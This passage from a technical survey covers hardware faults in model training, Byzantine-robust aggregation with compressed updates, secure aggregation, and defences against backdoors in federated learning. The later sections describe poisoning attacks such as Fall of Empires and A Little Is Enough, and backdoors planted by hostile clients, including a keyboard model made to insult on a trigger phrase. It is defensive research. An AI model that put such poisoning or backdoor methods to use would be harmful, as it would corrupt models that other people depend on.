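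The drift was often harmless. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and their answers differed from that model's no more than they would after shuffling the training data. In one run, though, the loss jumped near the end of training, and accuracy on that task was zero, compared with 90.8% on the healthy machine. The same faulty machine produced normal models on two other tasks. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, found that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training is to begin with.

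Defective chips are hard to find in advance. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, 2026) ran the same small training job 50 times on a graphics processor (GPU) at ByteDance that had already produced wrong results, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication that produced errors only for inputs in certain numerical ranges. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (*SDCs in the Wild*, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Zheng and colleagues report that standard tests miss more than 60% of defective devices, while Lei and colleagues report that one widely used diagnostic suite misses about 30%.

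### Which wrong bits matter

Real faults occur unpredictably, so other researchers introduce faults deliberately. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits in the inputs of a GPU's matrix multiplications while it trained language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss, as expected from the arithmetic for 0.5. The effects of faults in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, mostly faded, but faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did much more harm because they directly corrupted the update.

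They also found a problem with gradient clipping, a standard safeguard that shrinks a gradient $g$ to a maximum length $\tau$ by multiplying it by $\tau/\|g\|$. If a damaged gradient is so large that its length overflows to infinity, this factor becomes zero, and so does the whole gradient. Clipping then prevents a huge update but discards all the work of that step, including every other machine's if the gradients have already been averaged.

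*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared faults in different parts of a language model. In the attention mechanism, the model matches a query from one word against keys from the others to decide which words to draw on. Faults in queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end of training. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass caused visible jumps in the loss that later faded. A system that checks only for sudden jumps would therefore tend to miss the faults with the most lasting effects.

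In the backward pass, the location mattered less than the size of the gradients. Flipping exponent bit $j$ (counting from 0 for the lowest) multiplies a number by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. A gradient of $2^{-20}$, about one millionth, has a 0 at bit 4, so a flip there multiplies it by 65,536. Xia and colleagues multiply the loss by $2^{15}$ before the backward pass and divide the gradients by the same factor afterwards. During the pass, the example gradient becomes $2^{-5}$, which has a 1 at bit 4, so the same flip divides it by 65,536 and does far less harm. Scaling does not protect against flips in the highest exponent bit, which stays 0 for any number below 2.

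### Detecting a fault and repeating the step

Repeating a calculation can catch errors, but repeating everything doubles the amount of computation. Checksums inside the calculation require less. If $C = AB$ for two matrices, the row sums of $C$ must equal $A$ times the row sums of $B$. Ma and colleagues found that such checks did not reliably detect the faults on their machines and recommended recomputation instead. One difficulty is that language models train with 16-bit numbers, whose ordinary rounding errors can look like faults.

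Lei and colleagues combined the two approaches in AEGIS, ByteDance's detection system. It computes the checksums from the more precise intermediate sums that GPUs keep internally. It repeats a calculation only if the checksum looks suspicious, using time when the GPU would otherwise be idle. Training already performs some calculations twice to save memory, and AEGIS compares the two results. Across 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Most of these incidents did not trigger the usual alarms for infinite or undefined values.

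Altenbernd and colleagues don't check individual calculations. They watch for sudden changes in $R_t$, the typical size of a parameter change in step $t$, measured in whichever group of parameters changes most. The system repeats the step if

$$|R_t - R_{t-1}| > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average change in $R_t$ early in training, $\Delta G_t$ is the increase in the gradient's length since the last step, and $\alpha$, here 0.05, sets the sensitivity. It also repeats any step whose gradient is infinite or undefined. They tested this with a fault about every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps. The table shows the loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps.

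| Parameters | No faults | Faults | Faults, suspicious steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without detection, each fault set training back 30 to 40 steps. The faults were much more frequent than in real data centres, and the researchers switched them off while the system repeated a step, whereas a real defective chip would not stop producing them.

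TrainSDC uses a separate defence for each kind of fault. It computes all queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it measures how much certain layers amplify their input on each machine and compares this with the median of the other machines. The scaling by $2^{15}$ protects the backward pass. Xia and colleagues tested TrainSDC on models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, with faults in almost every step. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, unprotected training diverged, while TrainSDC kept perplexity within 0.2 of fault-free training. When tested separately, the comparison between machines caught 85% of these large faults in one model and 67% in the other, but only 35% and 15% of faults that corrupted ten values.

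TrainSDC slowed training by 1.65% on the larger model and 6.76% on the smaller one. Altenbernd and colleagues had measured a slowdown of about 1% for their own method, but Xia and colleagues measured 11 to 12% for it. The slowdown evidently depends on how well the check is built into the training software.

### Clients the server cannot rerun

All of these experiments used data-centre hardware controlled by one operator, who can see the data and repeat any step, and none involved federated clients. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020) describes the federated version of the problem. Its clients follow the protocol honestly, but in some rounds a hardware or software fault can turn a client's update into an arbitrary vector. This makes the client Byzantine, even though it isn't deliberately attacking the system.

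Typical faults would probably matter little in a large federation. If 100 clients with equal weight each send one gradient of similar length, and one gradient has the worst error that Ma and colleagues measured, 5.1%, the average is off by about 0.05%. Ordinary differences between clients' data are much larger. A client that takes hundreds of local steps has more time to drift, and its reported loss could look normal throughout. But it starts the next round from the shared model, so the drift in its own copy can't build up over all of training the way it did on the faulty machines.

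The rare extreme values are more dangerous, but the server can catch many of them without seeing any of the clients' data. It can reject updates that contain infinite or undefined numbers and limit the length of the rest. If the server clips each update before averaging, an overflow wastes only one client's work, whereas clipping only the average can lose the whole round. However, as the incidents at ByteDance show, most corrupted calculations don't produce such obvious values.

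For the rest, the server depends on checks that the client runs itself:

| Method | Slowdown in data-centre tests | Could one client run it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 0.86% | Yes, if its training software is deterministic |
| Jumps in update size (Altenbernd and colleagues) | About 1%, or 11–12% in the tests by Xia and colleagues | Yes |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% and 6.76% | Partly: the comparison needs several machines with the same model |
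| Exact replay (Zheng and colleagues) | 3% during the initial search | Only with a second set of machines and the same data |

Comparing machines is a less reliable way to find faulty hardware in federated learning than in a data centre. In a data centre, all copies of the model have the same parameters and are usually trained on the same mixture of data, so a machine that behaves differently is probably faulty. Federated clients have different data from the start, and their models diverge as soon as local training begins, so an unusual update may come from a working machine at a hospital with rare cases. Robust aggregation can limit the influence of such an update but can't determine whether faulty hardware or unusual data caused it.

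A server could ask a client to train twice from the same model, with the same data in the same order, and compare fingerprints of the two updates. This would expose no data, and it would reveal many faults, because the faults that Lei and colleagues observed did not recur in every run. But it doubles the client's work and misses any fault that produces the same error both times. It also requires software that gives identical results on every healthy run. Zheng and colleagues found that this kind of determinism caused almost no slowdown on ByteDance's GPUs, but they controlled the entire system.

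It is uncertain how often clients would need such checks. The AEGIS figures amount to one detected incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Twenty organisations that each train on 64 similar GPUs for a month would use about 0.9 million GPU-hours, so they could expect an incident in roughly every second run. The rate could be much higher for phones and older office computers, which have not been through a data centre's tests and often lack error-correcting memory. All the faults that AEGIS found came from permanently defective GPUs that failed repeatedly. An organisation that joins every round could therefore find and replace its bad hardware, but the server would have no history to check for a phone that takes part only once.

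## Combining compression with robust aggregation, from BROADCAST to RoSDHB

Robust aggregation limits the influence of faulty and hostile clients even when the server cannot tell them from honest ones with unusual data. With $n$ clients, of which up to $f$ may be Byzantine, these are the most common rules:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
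- The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the updates.
- Krum scores each update by its average squared distance to the $n-f$ nearest updates, itself included, and returns the one with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several updates with low scores.

Suppose five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for some parameter, and two attackers send −50. The plain average is about −13.6. Both medians and the trimmed mean give 0.9, and Krum gives 1.0, which is also the average of the honest values.

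The usual measure of such a rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robustness. It requires that for any $n$ vectors $x_i$ and any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them, with average $\bar x_S$,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

The rule's squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the honest updates' mean squared distance from their own average. The inequality must hold for every possible group of clients because the server doesn't know which ones are honest. It limits the size of the error but not its direction, so it doesn't rule out a targeted backdoor that needs only a small change.

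No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose 10 of 13 clients send 0 and three send 1. If the three are attackers, the honest values have no spread, so the rule has to return 0. But the three may instead be honest clients with unusual data, with three attackers among those sending 0. The rule still returns 0, while the honest average is 0.3, so the squared error is 0.09. The honest spread is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and 0.09/0.21 is 3/7, which equals $f/(n-2f)$.

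For 10 Byzantine clients among 100, this minimum is 0.125. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, derived formulas that place Krum's smallest valid $\kappa$ in this case between 1.2 and 6.6, and Multi-Krum's, with the 90 best updates, between 0.5 and 2.6. Krum does worse because it returns a single client's update, which can be far from the average even with very few attackers.

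The example of the 13 clients also shows why disagreement between honest clients limits how small the error can get. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so more rounds don't help it tell them apart. Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, note that without some limit on the differences between honest clients, an attacker could send anything and pass for a client with unrepresentative data. This holds whether the clients differ in their photographs or in their values.

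### How compression weakens robust rules

The spread on the right-hand side of the inequality includes any differences that compression adds. Suppose all $h$ honest clients have the same gradient $g$, so that without compression their spread is zero and the rule has to return $g$ exactly. Now each client applies random-k with its own random choice of coordinates, which is called a mask. Each message then has an expected squared error of $(d/k-1)\|g\|^2$, and because the errors are independent, the expected spread is

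$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{h}\Big)\Big(\frac{d}{k}-1\Big)\|g\|^2$$

If clients send one coordinate in a hundred, the spread is about 99 times the squared norm of the gradient. Even with the best possible $\kappa$ of 0.125, the inequality allows an error 3.5 times as long as the gradient.

The bound reflects a real failure, because for any given coordinate about 99% of the clients send nothing, which the server reads as zero. The coordinate-wise median is therefore zero for practically every parameter, and the model stops learning even without an attack. A trimmed mean that drops the ten highest and ten lowest of 100 values has the same problem, because it discards the values from the one or two clients that did send the coordinate. Majority voting on signs avoids this, since every client sends a sign for every coordinate.

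If all clients use the same mask, the honest clients' messages are identical and the spread is zero again. The rule then returns the compressed gradient, whatever the attackers send. Its expected squared error relative to $g$ is still $(d/k-1)\|g\|^2$, but the error is unbiased and tends to cancel over many rounds.

The problem also occurs with other kinds of sparsification. Yang, Wang and Li (2023), in *FedREP*, calculated the expected distance between two clients' messages under any form of sparsification. A coordinate adds only the difference between the clients' values if both send it, but its full value if only one does. Suppose two clients have the updates (5, 4.9) and (4.9, 5), whose squared distance is 0.02. After top-1 sparsification, they send (5, 0) and (0, 5), whose squared distance is 50.

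Researchers have tried two remedies. In one, clients compress a quantity that shrinks during training, so the spread that compression adds shrinks too. In the other, all clients send the same coordinates.

### Compressing differences

Zhu and Ling (2021), in *BROADCAST*, took the former approach. They began by proving what compression does to the geometric median. When no client is hostile and the server averages, an unbiased compressor forces it to take smaller steps, but the final error in their bound stays the same. With the geometric median, compression adds up to $2C_\alpha^2\omega$ times the mean squared norm of the honest gradients to the squared error of each aggregate, where

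$$C_\alpha = \frac{2-2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}$$

and $\alpha$ is the share of Byzantine clients. In their experiments, 20 of 70 clients were Byzantine and the honest ones sent a tenth of their coordinates, so $C_\alpha = 10/3$, $\omega = 9$ and the factor is 200. Averaging escapes this because the average of unbiased messages is itself unbiased. The median of unbiased messages generally is not, as the zeros above show.

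In BROADCAST, each client and the server keep identical copies of a vector $h_i$, and the client compresses only the difference between its gradient $g_i$ and this vector:

$$\hat g_i = h_i + C(g_i-h_i), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \lambda\, C(g_i-h_i)$$

The server computes the geometric median of the estimates $\hat g_i$. As in EF21, the compression error shrinks as $h_i$ approaches the gradient, because the difference being compressed shrinks. Unlike EF21, BROADCAST uses unbiased compressors and moves $h_i$ only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to $\hat g_i$ each time, a tenth by default in the experiments.

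This works only if $g_i$ converges, but a gradient computed on randomly drawn examples keeps fluctuating. BROADCAST therefore adds SAGA, a method for reducing sampling noise. The client stores the latest gradient for each of its training examples. When it draws an example, it computes the new gradient, subtracts the stored gradient for that example and adds the average of all stored gradients. Storing these gradients takes a lot of memory for a neural network. A client with 600 images and the 1.66-million-parameter digit classifier would need about 4 GB. For a 7-billion-parameter language model, the gradient for each training example would take 28 GB.

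Zhu and Ling tested three attacks on logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss. The attackers sent random noise, the honest average multiplied by −3, or vectors that made the sum of all updates zero. When updates were compressed without using difference vectors, the last two attacks left large errors. BROADCAST did slightly better than the same method without compression, because the attackers had to compress their messages too.

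The convergence theorem doesn't cover these experiments. It requires $\omega C_\alpha^2 \le \mu^2/(56L^2)$, where $L$ and $\mu$ are the upper and lower limits on how fast the gradient changes. Since $C_\alpha$ is at least 2 and $\mu$ is at most $L$, $\omega$ can be at most 1/224, so a client using random-k would have to send 99.6% of its coordinates.

Later methods removed this restriction. Byz-VR-MARINA, from 2023, works for non-convex losses but has clients send uncompressed gradients from time to time to clear the accumulated error. Rammal and colleagues' Byz-DASHA-PAGE never sends uncompressed gradients after the start. In each round, client $i$ does the following:

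1. It updates $h_i$, its own estimate of its gradient. With a small probability $p$ it computes the gradient on all its data. Otherwise it estimates from a small batch how much the gradient has changed since the last round and adds this to the old $h_i$.
2. It compresses the change in $h_i$, together with a correction for past compression errors, and sends the result:
$$m_i = C\big(h_i^{(t+1)}-h_i^{(t)}-a\,(g_i^{(t)}-h_i^{(t)})\big)$$
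3. The client and the server both add $m_i$ to $g_i$, the server's running estimate of the client's gradient.

The server then applies a robust rule to the estimates $g_i$. The term $g_i-h_i$ is the current error in the server's estimate, and $a$ sets how much of it the client tries to correct per round. Both parts of the message shrink as training converges, which reduces the noise that can hide attackers' updates.

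In the bounds, Byz-DASHA-PAGE also has a lower error floor than Byz-VR-MARINA, by a factor of roughly $1/p$, which is at least 100 when clients send 1% of their coordinates. Rammal and colleagues compared the methods on logistic regression with 16 clients, three of them Byzantine. Byz-DASHA-PAGE converged faster under all four attacks they tried. With uneven data, every method stopped some distance from the solution, and Byz-VR-MARINA stopped furthest away.

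Both of these methods need unbiased compressors, which rules out top-k. Byz-EF21, by Rammal and colleagues, works with top-k by combining EF21 with robust aggregation, but it requires every client to compute exact gradients and has a higher floor, proportional to $\kappa+\sqrt\kappa$ instead of $\kappa$. With one attacker among 11 clients and the best possible $\kappa$ of 1/9, the floor is four times as high. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) brought the floor back to $\kappa$ and allowed small batches. In this method, each client takes a running average of its gradients, then a running average of that average, and compresses the difference between the result and the server's estimate. Double averaging has roughly half the variance of ordinary momentum when the averages run over many rounds. Each client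 stores both averages and a copy of the server's estimate, each as long as the model.

### RoSDHB and the shared mask

Gupta and colleagues chose the other remedy. In their method, RoSDHB (robust sparsified distributed heavy-ball), all clients send the same coordinates and the server does the smoothing:

1. The server draws a random mask of $k$ coordinates and sends it out with the model.
2. Each client computes its gradient and sends the $k$ values at those coordinates. A Byzantine client can send any $k$ values.
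3. For each client, the server puts the values back in their places, multiplies them by $d/k$ and fills the rest with zeros. The result is $\tilde g_i$.
4. It updates a separate momentum vector for each client, $m_i \leftarrow \beta m_i + (1-\beta)\tilde g_i$.
5. It applies a robust rule to the momentum vectors and moves the model by $\gamma$ times the result.

The momentum is necessary because a shared mask removes only the spread that separate masks would add. Where honest gradients differ, scaling by $d/k$ multiplies their spread in a single round by $d/k$ on average. Momentum reduces this increase by averaging over rounds, each of which uses a different mask. If the honest gradients differ by a constant amount, the proof bounds the eventual spread of the momentum vectors at $(1-\beta)d/k+\beta$ times the uncompressed spread. With $\beta = 0.8$ and a tenth of the coordinates, the values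 in one of the experiments, this factor is 2.8, compared with 10 without momentum.

The convergence theorem holds for smooth losses, convex or not, and uses the measure of heterogeneity with constants $G$ and $B$. If $\kappa B^2 \le 1/7$, the step size is at most $\gamma = k/(23200\,dL)$, and $\beta=\sqrt{1-24\gamma L}$, then after $T$ rounds

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|^2 \le \frac{1}{1-\kappa B^2}\left(\frac{45\,(f(x^{(0)})-f^*)}{\gamma T} + 216\,\kappa G^2\right)$$

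where $f$ is the average loss of the honest clients, $f^*$ its minimum and $\hat x$ a model picked at random from all the rounds.

The $G^2$ term is the error that remains because honest clients' gradients differ. It doesn't contain $d/k$, so compression slows convergence but doesn't increase the remaining error. Gupta and colleagues show that if the server uses the best possible aggregation rule, no algorithm can reduce this error by more than a constant factor. The condition on $\kappa B^2$ is strict, though. If $B = 1$, even the best rule meets it only when at most one client in nine is Byzantine.

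The theorem's constants are too conservative to guide practice. When clients send a tenth of their coordinates, the largest permitted step is $1/(232{,}000\,L)$, compared with about $1/L$ for ordinary gradient descent, and the momentum would have to average over some 19,000 rounds. For any smooth loss, the squared gradient norm at the starting point is at most $2L$ times the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The first term of the bound falls below this value only after about five million rounds. The experiments lasted 250 to 300 rounds, with step sizes of 0.16 to 0.7 chosen by trial and error. They provide the evidence that RoSDHB works at ordinary speeds, while the theorem shows how the error depends on compression and attackers.

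A RoSDHB client needs half as much memory as a Byz-DASHA-PAGE client because it stores two full-length vectors, the model and the gradient, instead of four. For a 7-billion-parameter model at 32 bits, that is 56 GB instead of 112 GB. The server needs the same amount of memory for both methods, two vectors per client plus two more, or about 1.2 TB for twenty organisations. RoSDHB's server also needs messages from the same clients round after round to keep their momentum up to date, so the method doesn't suit phones that take part only once.

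Clients also save bandwidth because they don't have to send the positions of their coordinates. Sending 1% of the coordinates of the same model takes 280 MB instead of 560 MB. The server doesn't have to send the mask either if everyone generates it from a shared random seed. The clients' saving over Byz-DASHA-PAGE is smaller than it looks, because a client with its own random mask could also send a seed instead of a list of positions. The download remains uncompressed, and clients communicate after every gradient step. Gupta and colleagues leave local steps for future work.

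### What the attacks did in the experiments

Gupta and colleagues trained a 12,000-parameter digit classifier and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Ten honest clients had moderately uneven data, and the server combined updates with the trimmed mean. One to five attackers tried two strategies. In Fall of Empires, the attackers send the honest average multiplied by a constant, which may be negative, to push the model backwards. In A Little Is Enough, they shift the honest average by a multiple of the honest clients' standard deviation in each coordinate, so that the false updates blend in with the real ones. For RoSDHB, Gupta and colleagues tuned the strength of each attack to move the aggregate as far as possible from the honest average.

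The table shows how many rounds the digit classifier needed to reach 85% accuracy under Fall of Empires, averaged over five runs.

| Coordinates sent | RoSDHB, 1 attacker | Byz-DASHA-PAGE, 1 attacker | RoSDHB, 3 attackers | Byz-DASHA-PAGE, 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81 | 161 | 134 | 193 |
| 10% | 21 | 117 | 33 | 185 |
| 30% | 12 | 109 | 21 | 192 |
| 50% | 11 | 95 | 18 | 117 |
| 100% | 11 | 20 | 18 | 35 |

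RoSDHB needed the least communication when clients sent 10% of each update. With one attacker, each client sent about 24,000 numbers in total to reach the target, compared with 125,000 without compression. At 5%, the total rose to 48,000 because training took four times as many rounds as at 10%.

When clients sent at most 10% of the coordinates, RoSDHB ended with over 92.5% accuracy on the digits, compared with about 88.5% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, at over 70% for RoSDHB and about 44% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. On the digits with very uneven client data, one attacker and 10% of the coordinates sent, RoSDHB reached 93.7% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE 71.9%.

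In theory, compression and attackers worsen each other's effects when $B$ is above zero. The evidence for this is mixed. On CIFAR-10, reducing the share of coordinates sent from 75% to 25% changed the number of rounds needed for 40% accuracy only from 28 to 25 with one attacker, but raised it from 68 to 87 with three. On the digits, sending 5% of the coordinates instead of all of them multiplied the number of rounds by seven to eight in both cases.

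The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the shared mask. RoSDHB was already almost twice as fast without compression, when the mask makes no difference. The researchers tuned the learning rate of both methods but took Byz-DASHA-PAGE's momentum from a formula. Their appendix describes Byz-DASHA-PAGE differently from Rammal and colleagues, with the server aggregating the compressed messages $m_i$ instead of the running estimates $g_i$. If the code follows the appendix, the experiments tested a different method. In theory, compression should harm Byz-DASHA-PAGE less than RoSDHB when there are many clients and few attackers. The experiments had only ten honest clients, so they did not cover that case.

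### Secure aggregation and FedREP

All of these rules require the server to see each client's update. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server because they can reveal private data. *DisAgg* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which clients round their updates to whole numbers and add masks that cancel in the sum. These masks are random numbers, unlike the coordinate masks of RoSDHB. Suppose two clients hold 3 and 5, calculate modulo 100, and have secretly agreed on the random number 40. One sends 3 + 40 = 43, and the other sends 5 − 40, which is 65 modulo 100. The server adds these to get 108, which is 8 modulo 100. This reveals the sum of the two values but nothing else about them.

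A sum is enough to compute an average but not a median, because different sets of updates can have the same sum and different medians. Krum needs the distances between individual updates, which can't be computed from the sum. Cryptography can in principle run such rules on encrypted updates, but *PRoVeFL* (2026) notes that the comparisons they depend on are still resource-intensive. Many private systems therefore enforce only simple checks, such as a maximum length for each update.

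Secure aggregation also conflicts with ordinary sparsification. A client that sends only its own largest coordinates would have to add random masks to all the zeros as well, and the message would be as long as before. A common set of coordinates solves this problem, just as it reduces the spread for the robust rule. This is the basis of FedREP, which Yang and colleagues designed for organisations that can join every round. One round with $m$ clients works as follows:

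1. Each client adds its stored errors to its update and proposes its largest $K/m$ coordinates. It can replace some of them with random ones to conceal which were largest.
2. The server combines the proposals into one list of at most $K$ coordinates and sends it to everyone.
3. The server randomly divides the clients into small groups. Secure aggregation gives it the average update of each group on the listed coordinates.
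4. It applies a robust rule to the group averages, and the clients store whatever they did not send.

The group size is a compromise between privacy and robustness. One attacker can spoil the average of its whole group, so more than half of the groups must be free of attackers. In the experiments, seven of 32 clients were Byzantine. Groups of two left at least nine of the 16 averages clean, but with groups of four, the attackers could spoil seven of the eight averages, and no robust rule would help. If all groups were the same size, two was therefore the largest size that guaranteed a clean majority.

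But in a group of two, a client that shares its own update with the server reveals its partner's. Even without such help, the server may be able to work out individual updates over time, because the groups change every round. If the updates changed little between rounds, the server could calculate all three updates from the averages of A and B, B and C, and A and C.

The privacy protection for the proposed coordinates is also weak. Yang and colleagues prove that the random replacements provide differential privacy, which limits how much a client's choice can affect the probability of any message the server sees. With the settings used in the experiments, the formula allows this probability to change by a factor of about 100 million. In the main comparisons they switched the replacements off, which leaves no formal guarantee.

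Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on evenly mixed CIFAR-10 images and sent 5% of the coordinates. FedREP was about as accurate as an earlier compressed method without secure aggregation under two attacks, and more accurate under a third, A Little Is Enough. Replacing up to 95% of the proposed coordinates with random ones hardly affected accuracy. FedREP has a weaker theoretical guarantee than RoSDHB because, when there are attackers, its error floor rises with compression even if all clients have the same data.

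Other designs keep individual updates private without small groups, but they need stronger assumptions or more traffic. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2025) splits the work between two servers that must not share information. One server compares each client's update with a reference computed on a small trusted dataset, and learns only the update's length and its similarity to the reference. To reduce the computation needed for this encrypted comparison, the servers first shrink every update with the same random projection. By the paper's formula, a projection to about 1,300 numbers is enough to preserve the distance between two updates to within 10% with 99% probability, however large the model is. The projection reduced computation 25- to 35-fold compared with the uncompressed version, and the system withstood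 up to 40% Byzantine clients. The model still learns from the full updates, so compression errors affect only the comparison.

The 2025 protocol in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* needs neither a second server nor a trusted dataset. It privately replaces each update with an average of its nearest neighbours, which brings honest updates closer together, and then applies a rule such as Krum. More than two thirds of the clients must be honest. Each client's traffic grows with the square of the number of clients. With twenty organisations and a 7-billion-parameter model, it is on the order of 11 TB per round, compared with 28 GB for sending the update uncompressed.

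## Whether compression filters out hostile updates, SparseFed, Neurotoxin and CRAFT

RoSDHB and similar methods stop compression from weakening a robust rule. Compression might also block some attacks itself. If the server applies only the largest coordinates of the combined update, a few attackers may rarely get their changes into the model. The evidence is mixed. SparseFed suppressed attacks this way, but Neurotoxin made attacks last longer by targeting the coordinates that honest clients rarely change. CRAFT used a compressor to detect hostile updates.

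SparseFed and Neurotoxin mainly concern backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, a keyboard model might complete one particular phrase with an insult. The model otherwise works normally, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

### Limiting the length of updates

In norm clipping, one of the simplest defences, the server shortens any client update longer than a limit $L$ to length $L$, as in gradient clipping. Without the limit, a single attacker could replace the shared model with its own. With 100 equally weighted clients and $L = 5$, each attacker can move the average by at most 0.05 per round.

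Small malicious updates can still add up over many rounds, and clipping becomes less effective as training converges. Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, point out that honest clients multiply their updates by a learning rate that falls toward zero, while an attacker can always send an update as long as the clipping limit allows. If honest updates have shrunk to a length of 0.01, an attacker's update can be 500 times as long. Lowering the limit together with the learning rate reduces this advantage, but clipping alone still failed in their tests on CIFAR-10. Attackers who controlled 2% of the clients made the model mislabel all 500 test images they had chosen.

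### Applying only the largest coordinates

SparseFed adds top-k sparsification on the server:

1. Each client sends its update, clipped to length $L$.
2. The server averages the updates and adds the average to a stored vector, which contains everything it has not yet applied.
3. It applies the $k$ largest coordinates of the sum to the model and keeps the rest for later rounds.

The server keeps the error-feedback memory, as in FetchSGD. It also uses momentum.

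Under clipping, an attacker can make a large change to a few coordinates or a small change to many, but not a large change to many. Suppose two of 100 clients are hostile and clipping limits each update to an L2 norm of 5. If both attackers put their whole update into one coordinate, they move its average by 0.1. But a backdoor usually requires changes to many parameters. If they spread their updates evenly over 10,000 coordinates, each attacker can change a coordinate by only 0.05, and together they move its average by 0.001. Coordinates on which the 98 honest clients agree on a change of 0.05 move by 0.049, so they rank far higher than the attackers' coordinates.

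Top-k gives no protection without clipping, because the attackers can enlarge their update until it fills all $k$ places. In the tests without clipping, they again succeeded on every chosen image.

The server's memory partly undermines this defence because it stores changes that miss the top $k$. If attackers repeat a hostile change of 0.001 for 50 rounds and honest clients do not cancel it, the stored total grows to 0.05 and can compete with the honest changes. Top-k therefore delays a persistent attack on coordinates that honest clients barely change, but doesn't necessarily stop it.

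SparseFed in its basic form also saves no upload bandwidth, because each client must upload its whole update for the server to find the largest coordinates of the average. Panda and colleagues tested another version, based on FetchSGD, in which clients send sketches of their clipped updates. This version cut total traffic tenfold, and the attacks remained weak.

Unlike a median or Krum, SparseFed doesn't need to compare individual updates. It could therefore run under secure aggregation if each client proved that its hidden update has length at most $L$. Panda and colleagues outline such a proof and estimate that a phone would need less than 30 seconds to compute it, but they did not implement it.

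### How far an early disturbance can spread

Robust aggregation rules usually limit the error in a single round. Panda and colleagues wanted to limit it over a whole training run. A small hostile change in an early round alters the model, so honest clients compute different updates in the next round, and the difference can grow even if the attackers do nothing more.

Their measure is the certified radius, an upper bound on the distance between the final model trained under attack and the one the same training would have produced without attackers. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all parameters. The bound holds for any attack that changes the average update by at most $\rho$ per round, measured the same way.

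The bound depends on how strongly honest updates react to a change in the model. Suppose the attacked and clean models are a distance $r$ apart, and no coordinate of the honest update differs between them by more than $cr$. With $d$ coordinates, the two updates differ by at most $dcr$. After a round with learning rate $\lambda$, the new distance is at most

$$(1+\lambda dc)\,r + \lambda\rho$$

With top-k, each model changes in only $k$ coordinates. The two models may use different ones, so at most $2k$ coordinates matter, and the limit becomes

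$$(1+2\lambda kc)\,r + \lambda(\rho+2\gamma)$$

The extra term $2\gamma$ is the price of sparsity. It arises because the update that the server applies can differ from the full average by up to $\gamma$ in each of the two models. Panda and colleagues combine all rounds into a single formula. If $\Lambda$ is the sum of the learning rates, the certified radius is

$$\Lambda(1+dc)^{\Lambda}\rho \ \text{ without top-}k, \qquad \Lambda(1+2kc)^{\Lambda}(\rho+2\gamma) \ \text{ with it.}$$

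The base of the power thus falls from $1+dc$ to $1+2kc$. For the image classifier in their CIFAR-10 tests, $d$ is about 6.6 million and $k$ can be as low as 1,000. They calculate $c = 1/4$ for a single-layer network. If $c$ were the same for the larger network, the base would fall from about 1.6 million to 501 with $k = 1{,}000$.

However, the proof of this formula is wrong because it uses Bernoulli's inequality in a direction that holds only for learning rates of 1 or more. The rates in the CIFAR-10 experiments were at most 0.2, and at such rates the formula can give a radius smaller than the true distance. The limits for a single round are still valid, and an algorithm in the paper's appendix applies them one round at a time.

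Those limits are too loose to guarantee anything in practice. At a learning rate of 0.1 and with the values above, they allow the distance to grow 51-fold per round with top-k and about 164,000-fold without it. Both limits become meaningless within a few rounds, and training lasted 2,400 rounds. The sparsity term is also large. If 2% of clients are hostile and top-k leaves out half of the update's total absolute value, $2\gamma$ is 200 times $\rho$. The sparsity term remains even when there are no attackers and the two models would be identical.

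The theory therefore explains why changing fewer coordinates might slow the spread of an attack, but the evidence for this effect comes from experiments. On CIFAR-10, the distance between the attacked and clean models was 31,000 with SparseFed and 73,000 with clipping alone. Distance is only a rough guide to a backdoor's success, though. The model trained with Bulyan, a rule that combines Krum with trimming, ended further from the clean model than the one trained with the trimmed mean (68,000 against 64,000), but the attack succeeded less often against Bulyan.

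### Simulations with thousands of devices

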